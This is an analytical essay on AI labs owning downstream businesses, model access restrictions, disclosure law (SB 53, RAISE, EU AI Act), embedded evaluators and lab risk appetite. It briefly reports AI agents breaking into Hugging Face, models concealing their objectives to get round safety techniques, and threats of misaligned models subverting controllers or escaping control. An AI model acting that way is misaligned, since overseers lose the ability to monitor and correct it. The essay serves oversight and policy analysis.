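Some observations should separate the two motives. They follow from the reasoning above, and nobody has tested how reliable they are.

| Observation | Suggests caution | Suggests self-interest | How it can mislead |
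|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the lab's own units | They pass the same checks as outsiders | They get the full model and comparable outsiders don't | The lab can watch its own staff more closely |
| Who qualifies | Rivals with a similar need get in | Rivals fail whatever safeguards they offer | The lab may admit a rival because it needs that rival's computing power |
| Changes over time | Access widens as safeguards improve | The limits outlast the danger | Each new model may bring new dangers |
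| Extent | Only dangerous abilities | Ordinary commercial abilities too | The same ability may be both useful and dangerous |
| Timing | Follows a test result | Follows a rival's purchase or launch | Both may happen in the same month |

How a lab treats its own units is the most telling of these, because a selfish lab would lose the most by being consistent there. But treating them differently isn't proof of bad faith, because ownership may let a lab supervise its own scientists more closely, as the safeguard example showed. The fair comparison is with an outside company that has the same need and accepts the same supervision.

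### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in stages. Besanson counts about 12 partners at the start, whereas TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received the preview since April. Besanson may have counted only the partners that Anthropic named.

Two months later, Anthropic found a way to sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model, both launched on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. On average, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In collaboration with the US government, Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

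In Besanson's terms, τ fell to roughly zero for most work and stayed positive only where the safeguards applied. This favours the safety explanation, because a lab protecting a coding business would have little reason to sell its best coding model to the public and withhold only the model's ability to attack computer systems.

Anthropic then widened access to Mythos itself. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by September the programmes for approved users covered both cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic expanded them again in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations in either field to apply. Mythos also costs the same as Fable. If Anthropic were restricting Mythos to profit from scarcity, it would probably charge approved users more.

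Rivals could also join, since Besanson lists Google and Microsoft among the Glasswing partners. Their inclusion is weaker evidence than it seems, because both companies invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power. Whether a small security company without that leverage could join would be a better test.

Overall, the evidence from cybersecurity points towards caution. It is less informative about the life sciences, where Anthropic runs its own drug programmes and may compete with the companies applying for Mythos.

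### Windsurf and Cursor

Labs have also refused customers for openly commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the access it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool whose users could choose among several labs' models. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf first issued before Cognition bought it, says that Windsurf got less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. Windsurf found some capacity through other suppliers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini.

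The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access mainly because it expected OpenAI to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity, and neither reason was about safety.

Anthropic's treatment of other customers shows that OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf mattered more than a shortage of capacity. According to American Bazaar, Windsurf did not get direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while coding tools such as Cursor and Devin did. A capacity shortage would explain some rationing, but not why Windsurf in particular went without. Competition with Claude Code doesn't explain it either, because Cursor also competed with Claude Code. Windsurf's paying users got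 direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 on 16 July 2025, after the OpenAI purchase had fallen through.

OpenAI's break with Cursor is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX, which by then owned the lab xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock to gain a coding product that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

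OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) states that OpenAI made the decision because it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but refused to supply future models during that period, citing its greater responsibility for how customers used its next model, Astra.

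This explanation has some merit, because a lab that relies on contracts to control how customers use a dangerous model has good reason to avoid a customer that breaks them. But OpenAI gave SpaceX no way to keep its access, such as passing an outside audit, and the contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. The decision also hurt a direct competitor at little cost, since Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its users' traffic. OpenAI may well have had both motives, and the public record doesn't show which one decided the matter.

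Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after it came to belong to a rival lab, as Windsurf would have if OpenAI had bought it. IDC (2026) suggests this may be because SpaceX's computing power is valuable to Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's treatment of a competitor depended on what the competitor could offer in return, much as the bargaining models predict.

In both cases a lab refused a customer access because another lab had bought that customer or was expected to. Ownership can therefore change the release decisions of labs that own nothing in the sector. A drug company that sells itself to one lab may gain better access to that lab's models but lose access to other labs' models. It would then be unable to switch to a more reliable model from another lab, even if its new owner allowed it, and would lose the safety benefit of switching that Xu and colleagues' work suggested.

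### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out several forms of restraint that news reports tended to run together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages that matter most here. Anthropic had

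- paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests;
- delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued and staff strengthened monitoring;
- delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

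Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's training delay did not affect models already on sale. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller internal research projects would continue. Anthropic also planned to try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one.

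The pause on general release is the measure that most resembles foreclosure, because Anthropic could keep using models that its customers couldn't buy. But the stated reason fits the decision reasonably well, since misuse classifiers mainly guard against strangers, and a lab might sensibly let its staff use a model before the classifiers were ready for the public. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one model, which a lab interested only in beating its customers would have been reluctant to do.

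Settling the matter requires knowing whether Anthropic's drug programmes in particular could use the unreleased models, and whether an outside drug company could have had them under equal supervision. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the condition for ending the pause has been met. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check whether the classifiers fall short, but confirming that they do would not show how Anthropic's own units use the models during the pause.

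Amodei describes the delays as costly, which would be good evidence of sincerity, but the cost is hard to see from outside. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news or thought that better security was worth a short delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. That is a real expense, but it doesn't show why the company kept a particular model from customers.

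If Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory is right, the cost of restraint is an even less reliable sign that a lab is acting to protect the public. In this theory, responsible practices attract employees, and sometimes customers and good press, so other labs copy them. To the extent that this works, these benefits offset part of the cost of restraint. That is good for safety, but it means that a self-interested lab might show restraint too.

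### Whether labs will keep their best models

Labs could make release restrictions permanent for business reasons. Alex Kantrowitz argues in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology, July 2026) that a lab's best strategy depends on its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are level, they should compete by selling products built on their models. A lab with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may do best to keep its newest model to itself and build products that competitors with older models can't match.

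The Chicago objection applies to this argument as well. If a better model lets a customer earn an extra $10 million, a lab with a narrow lead could in principle charge nearly $10 million for it, so keeping the model makes business sense only if it earns the lab more than that. It might if usage-based prices can't capture the extra value, if a few months' head start wins customers who stay for years, or if the model's value depends on others not having it, as with a trading strategy that stops working once everyone uses it. But a narrow lead doesn't last long, and a lab that waited too long would be giving up sales after its advantage had gone.

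OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview that same week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". Altman promised in 2023 not to compete with customers, but OpenAI now sells Codex in competition with coding companies that use its models, so the revenue at stake is a better reason to believe his denial than his word is.

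Kantrowitz concedes that withholding its best models would probably cost a lab much of its income from selling access. Besanson puts sales to businesses, including access, at about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, and access alone at 34% of OpenAI's. On those figures, OpenAI has less to lose by withholding its models, so Altman's denial matters more than the same statement from Anthropic would.

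Neither lab would lose all of this revenue at once. It could keep selling older models, as Anthropic did during its pause, and lose only the customers who left for something better. But Anthropic's own businesses would have to grow enormously to use all the computing capacity it has committed to pay for. Coding products might soon use that much, but drug programmes could not. In the near term, the most likely outcome is probably that a lab uses each new model itself for some months before selling it, rather than never selling it.

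Safety concerns also give labs a reason to withhold models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and some people inside and outside the labs were discussing whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Customers might then have access to those models only through finished products in fields such as science and mathematics.

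Kantrowitz thinks labs might choose the same arrangement for commercial reasons, although this may seem unlikely. An independent drug company could then buy a product from the lab but could not query its strongest model, while scientists at the lab's own drug unit could do so every day. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

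## Evaluation disclosure: what outsiders learn when a model is used inside the company

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's dangers when the lab releases it and publishes a system card. If a lab gives a new model only to its own drug unit, outsiders may not learn what the model can do or even that it exists.

The delay matters even if the lab eventually releases the model. Suppose a lab gives a new model to its drug unit in February and starts selling the model in August. The unit's chemists will have used it for six months before the public sees any test results.

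Tests just before release also come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Monitoring could easily miss a drug unit in another building with its own managers and computers.

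### Why firms disclose, and when they stop

Economists have a reason to expect labs to publish good results even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know their product's quality and can stay silent about it but can't lie. In these models, buyers treat silence as bad news, which gives sellers a reason to disclose their product's quality if it is better than buyers would otherwise assume.

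Suppose the safety of labs' models is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outsiders value each model at the level of safety they expect it to have. If no lab published its evaluation results, outsiders would value every model at the average, 0.5. Labs with models above 0.5 would therefore publish. The remaining models would average 0.25, so labs above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst lab had not published.

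Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that this chain breaks if publishing is expensive. The expense that matters here is the proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses because a disclosure also informs its competitors. If that cost is c, a lab publishes only when x − c is at least the average quality of the labs that stay silent. When every lab below a threshold t is silent, their average is t/2. A lab exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so

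t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If publishing has a commercial cost of c = 0.05, the worst 10% of labs stay silent. At c = 0.2, 40% do, and at c = 0.5 no lab publishes. A higher cost also makes silence look less bad. Outsiders rate a silent lab at 0.05 when c is 0.05 and at 0.2 when c is 0.2, because some mediocre labs now keep quiet for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell these labs from one whose model scored 0.02.

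Internal use also weakens the argument because outsiders can't take a lab's silence as a sign of bad results if they don't know it has any results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied firms that may or may not have information. Suppose outsiders think a lab is as likely as not to have tested its model, and would value an untested model at 0.5. Even if publishing costs nothing, a lab whose model scores below about 0.41 will keep quiet and let outsiders think it may not have tested. A proprietary cost of 0.2 produces about as much silence. Keeping quiet is harder after a product launch, when everyone knows the model exists and expects results, than when only the lab's own staff use the model and outsiders don't know when to ask.

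### What owning a business does to the cost

A lab that owns a drug company may want to keep secret a result that it would advertise if it only sold drug companies access to its model. If it announced that its model predicts how proteins bind, rivals would learn what its scientists can now do, and perhaps which diseases they are likely to work on next.

If ownership raised the cost of disclosure, c, from 0.05 to 0.2, the share of labs that stay silent would rise from 10% to 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured c for an AI lab. The effect should depend on the kind of test. Ownership should barely change c for tests of how often a model deceives its supervisors, because the results are of little use to a rival chemist. It should raise c most for tests of ability in the sector where the lab owns a business. In biology, these include many of the tests that matter most to public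 safety.

The downstream business can also bring in regulators and customers who insist on disclosure. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine, and a hospital can refuse to buy it, until they see the evidence. Suppose silence costs the lab an additional amount d in lost approvals or sales, so that the threshold becomes 2(c − d). If c is 0.2 and d is 0.15, only 10% of labs stay silent, the same share as before ownership raised c. If d exceeds c, every lab discloses.

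This pressure may not produce the disclosure that the public needs. A drug regulator mostly wants to know whether the medicine works and is safe, which its makers can show without describing the model that suggested the molecule. The regulator can also accept the evidence in confidence. This lowers c because competitors never see the information, so governments can obtain more from labs by promising not to publish it, but customers, researchers and rival labs' safety teams then learn nothing. The theory also assumes that whatever a firm does disclose is true. The record of stock analysts whose employers had conflicts of interest gives some reason to doubt that.

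### California: is a subsidiary a third party?

Laws can require disclosure instead of leaving it voluntary, but they must specify what triggers the requirement. A useful test case is a lab that trains a very large model and does not release it, but lets one drug company it wholly owns use it.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, but not more efficient models below that threshold, however capable they are. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

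To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab that supplied a single customer, such as an independent drug company, would therefore have to publish, even if it imposed the tightest restrictions.

A lab may have to publish a report when the drug company using its model is its own, depending on what "third party" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. The lab could argue that a third party is someone outside the corporate group, so it doesn't have to publish. An opponent could reply that a subsidiary is a separate legal person, and that legislators, who defined "affiliate", could have excluded affiliates from "third party" if they had wanted to. Both arguments are plausible, and a lab that wanted secrecy would presumably choose the first.

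The question arises only for arrangements close to full ownership. Customers under supply contracts and partners that pay royalties are plainly third parties, and a joint venture that the lab doesn't control probably is too. Drug programmes that the lab runs itself, as Anthropic does, are plainly internal. So chemists using a model could trigger a public report if they worked for a customer, but not if the lab hired them to do the same work with it.

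If the subsidiary's work counts as internal use, the lab still has duties:

- Its published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.
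- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will get an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that keeps misjudging whether compounds are toxic would not normally meet it.

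A lab shouldn't be able to treat its drug company as part of itself when deciding whether it has deployed a model, but as a separate company when listing its internal uses. SB 53's definitions don't rule this out, because the law also leaves "internal use" undefined. The state could prevent this by requiring labs to treat each affiliate as either part of the lab or a separate company for both purposes.

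Ownership can also increase a lab's duties. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A lab earning $50 million would normally be exempt from the heavier rules, but they would apply if a drug company with $10 billion in sales owned it. The same would be true of a lab owned by a rich hedge fund.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The fine alone would not deter a lab that expected to lose $30 million by revealing what its drug unit could do, though a public finding that the lab had broken a safety law might cost it much more.

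### New York and the federal challenge

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final, amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendments as making it easier to comply with both New York's and California's laws. The public report again depends on deployment, so if New York reads that word as California does, the same doubt arises about the subsidiary. Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's Department of Financial Services.

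Davis Polk notes that New York requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers must also file a statement of their current and recent ownership and update it when the ownership changes. This statement would identify a lab's owners but not the businesses the lab owns, such as a hedge fund. However, New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and demand additional information, so it could ask each lab to list its subsidiaries and the models they use. Since the department already supervises banks and insurers, it may understand sooner than most regulators why a trading subsidiary matters.

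Both states let a developer black out trade secrets and information that could harm security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. A lab that owns more businesses has more trade secrets to remove. But readers can draw conclusions from a gap only if they know about it, so the description still helps them.

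The federal government may yet override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, so the order can't do it alone. In late 2026 a national override was still a proposal.

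### Europe: when internal use stops being internal

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine the models' makers since August 2026. Most of the duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there in the course of business, for distribution or use, whether or not anyone pays.

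Under Recital 97 of the Act, a company that builds its own model into a product and sells the product has placed the model on the market. The model rules don't apply if the company uses the model only for internal processes that aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts but, unlike articles, don't bind them.

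For the wholly owned drug company, the answer depends on what "essential" means. If its scientists would not have found a medicine without the model, the model was arguably essential to a product that patients buy. The lab could argue that the research ended years before there was anything to sell. Its case would be stronger if the scientists worked in Boston and nobody in Europe used the model.

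A trading subsidiary might escape the European rule more easily, because it serves no outside customers if it trades only the lab's own money rather than managing other people's savings. The European rule therefore depends on what the business does for outsiders, while the Californian rule depends on who receives the model, regardless of how dangerous the model is to use.

In Europe, a subsidiary's use of a model may also not count as internal. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules treats supply as a transaction between two or more legal or natural persons, and a subsidiary is its own legal person. On that reading, a lab that gives its model to a subsidiary in Paris may already have supplied it. No court has yet tested this.

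The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A drug unit would struggle to use the scientific research exclusion for the lab's general-purpose model. The military exclusion covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so selling a model to an army doesn't exempt its civilian versions.

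The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, doesn't solve the timing problem. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. But they don't have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model until they are about to place it on the market, and they have to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

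| Law | Position in December 2026 | If the subsidiary counts as an outsider | If its use counts as internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Public report before or when it gets the model | Confidential summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Probably the same as in California | Quarterly summaries to the state |
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, with fines possible since August | Report to the AI Office, perhaps a public summary | Usually nothing, unless the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights |

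### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, labs began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could in principle see models that no customer has seen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic's reasoning fits the theory closely. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shows the evidence to METR, which publishes its conclusions.

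Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Under the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

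A lab may want to remove much of an evaluator's evidence, as an earlier project shows. Between August and October, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

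This is a clear example of a proprietary cost. It came from competition between labs, and nothing in Anthropic's explanation connects it to the company's drug programmes. A lab that owned a business in another industry would also want to keep the evidence from that business's competitors.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers with a different impression from the private one.

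The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Access to private material had changed the public account before. When METR (2026) used such material to review Anthropic's February report, it expected the public version to change in line with its updated review.

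Labs seem to redact less when the subject is less useful to competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is only weak evidence, because the two projects differed in other ways. But Verrecchia's model would predict it, since rivals can make much more money from knowing how a lab speeds up research than from knowing how its agents misbehave.

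OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November 2026, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the people controlling them, including during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
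- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will probably also test its monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

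Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will examine at least one internal-only model, but that it has agreed not to publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI gave an unreleased model to a business it owned, Transluce could report a serious fault in the model to the board but not to the public.

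Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the outside assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

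None of this access guarantees that outside assessors can see what happens in an owned business. The OpenAI assessments focus on training runs, internal evaluations and monitoring. Apollo's work on internal use comes closest to covering a subsidiary, but it would do so only if OpenAI included the subsidiary's records. At Anthropic, METR has roughly the same tools as the company's own risk teams, so it may see as much of the drug programmes as they do, which may be very little if the drug scientists keep their work in separate systems.

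An evaluator could fix much of this by asking which teams and companies can use each unreleased model and when each got access. According to Brinsa, METR has already placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, using the date when each became available to most Anthropic employees. The same date for a drug unit would show how long the unit had a model before the lab's customers did. Disclosing it would reveal little about the research itself, so it should do little competitive harm, except perhaps to a trading firm that didn't want anyone to know it had a new model.

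### Rules that don't wait for a release

Research on internal use has mostly concerned labs that use AI to build better AI. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that a misaligned model working on its own successors could escape human control, and that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. Drug and trading units fit the second worry better than the first, because they let a lab profit from a model it hasn't announced, and the money can pay for the next one.

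*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European rules and finds problems much like those of the drug subsidiary. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Rules that require an assessment at a single point in time can miss later changes to a system, and regulators depend on companies to tell them that the system exists. A subsidiary makes each of these problems worse because it adds a legal boundary that a lab can use to explain why its report left something out.

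One remedy is to require a lab to report when a model above some level of ability begins doing substantial work for anyone, including its own staff. This would treat drug companies the lab owns and independent ones alike, and remove the advantage that the present rules may give to ownership. It would also force labs to reveal some models earlier, which would help competitors and, for biology or cybersecurity, possibly attackers. A confidential report at first use, followed by a public one after a fixed delay, would reduce these risks without letting the lab decide how long the delay lasts.

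People disagree more about how much of the evidence should eventually become public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't simply verify labs' claims, because the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could check. If only a few evaluators with private access can examine the basis for a judgement, the field can't use it to develop better standards. METR accepted part of this criticism of its own work, conceding that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

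Anthropic is right that publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors. But when a lab owns a drug business, these two reasons for withholding evidence become hard to separate, because a result showing that a model can design a useful protein may interest both a weapon maker and a rival drug company. If the lab removes the result, the public can't tell which reason it had. An evaluator who has seen the result could report which reason the lab gave and whether it was convincing, and METR's new agreement with Anthropic appears to allow this.

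## Risk appetite: what a diversified lab stands to gain and to lose

Ownership could also change a lab's risk appetite. A lab that has finished training a model can release it immediately or spend several more months testing it. Releasing it early brings in money sooner but makes a serious accident more likely. One measure of the lab's risk appetite is the highest accident probability at which it would still release early. The same choice arises when a lab decides how soon its own drug unit may use a new model.

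### When it pays to go early

A lab that cares only about its own profits goes early if

g_M + g_D > p(V_M + sV_D)

where

- g_M and g_D are what the model business and the downstream business gain from going early;
- p is the chance that going early causes an accident that waiting would have prevented;
- V_M and V_D are the two businesses' franchise values, meaning the future profits each would lose if it failed or lost public trust;
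- s is the share of V_D that disappears along with the lab's reputation.

The left side is the gain and the right side is the expected loss, assuming that an accident destroys the whole model business. Dividing the gain by the value at risk gives the highest accident probability the lab will accept. The figures below are invented, and nobody has estimated them for a real lab. The model business is worth $30 billion and gains $2 billion from going early. The drug business is worth $20 billion.

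| Lab | Gain from going early | Expected loss at a 5% risk | Decision at 5% | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug business | 2 | 1.5 | Goes early | 6.7% |
| Drug business that gains nothing from haste | 2 | 2.5 | Waits | 4% |
| Drug business that gains 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Goes early | 6% |
| Drug business that gains 1, under a separate brand | 3 | 1.5 | Goes early | 10% |

A lab waits if it owns a drug business that shares its name and has no use for an early model, because the lab then has more to lose and nothing more to gain. If the drug business gains 1 from getting the model early, the lab goes ahead again. Giving the drug business a separate brand (s = 0) removes the lab's remaining caution, because the lab then collects the business's gain without putting the business at risk.

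At any given risk, owning a drug business makes a lab more cautious only if the business's expected loss, psV_D, exceeds its gain from going early, g_D. With a 5% risk and a shared name, both equal 1, so the drug business has no net effect. At a 6.5% risk, the expected loss is larger but the gain is unchanged, so the owner would wait, while a lab with no drug business would go early.

The fair comparison, as before, is with a lab that sells to drug companies and already earns part of g_D through fees. If an independent customer pays the lab half of its own gain from an early model, the lab gains 2.5 and accepts risks of up to 8.3%. An owner with a shared name (6%) is clearly more cautious than this seller, and an owner with a separate brand (10%) is less cautious. If the lab receives only 5% of the customer's gain through its standard metered rate, the seller's limit is 6.8%. With fees included,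 ownership adds caution when psV_D > (1 − φ)g_D, where φ is the share of the gain that the lab already receives.

The rule also assumes that the lab knows p. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If staff put the risk at 3%, all four labs in the table would go early, but if the true risk were 9%, only the lab with the separate brand would have wanted to. An error of that size matters more than most of the effects of ownership.

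### Franchise value

Most of the evidence that valuable companies take fewer risks comes from banking. Deposit insurance gives a bank's owners a reason to gamble, because they keep the winnings while the insurer repays depositors if the bank fails. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks mostly resisted this temptation for decades because regulation kept competitors out, which made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. In Keeley's account, growing competition then made licences less valuable and gave banks less reason to be careful, and large numbers of them failed in the 1980s. Among large bank holding companies, those with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders thought them safer.

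Competition between AI labs should have a similar effect. If it halved the value of the model business in the table to 15, a lab with no other business would accept a 13.3% risk instead of 6.7%. If the lab also owned a drug business worth 20, under the same name and with no use for an early model, it would accept only 5.7%. Patents protect a medicine's profits for years, however many AI labs enter the market. Owning a drug business therefore adds most to a lab's caution where competition has made selling models less profitable, provided that an accident would damage the drug business too.

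Keeley's evidence doesn't cover that proviso, because a bank that fails usually takes all its business with it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, offers a small test, because its rockets and Starlink internet service have different names from xAI's chatbot, Grok. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to certain markets because of regulators' inquiries into social media and AI. A separate brand didn't protect the parent completely. But $500 million is about 11% of the operating profit Starlink's division earned in 2025, and none of this shows that anyone cancelled a Starlink subscription over Grok.

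A valuable business can also fund larger risks. *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2020) tries to explain why many profitable banks bought untested financial products before the 2008 crisis. In the paper's model, a bank with a profitable core business can borrow more, so it can take larger risks outside that business even though it has more to lose.

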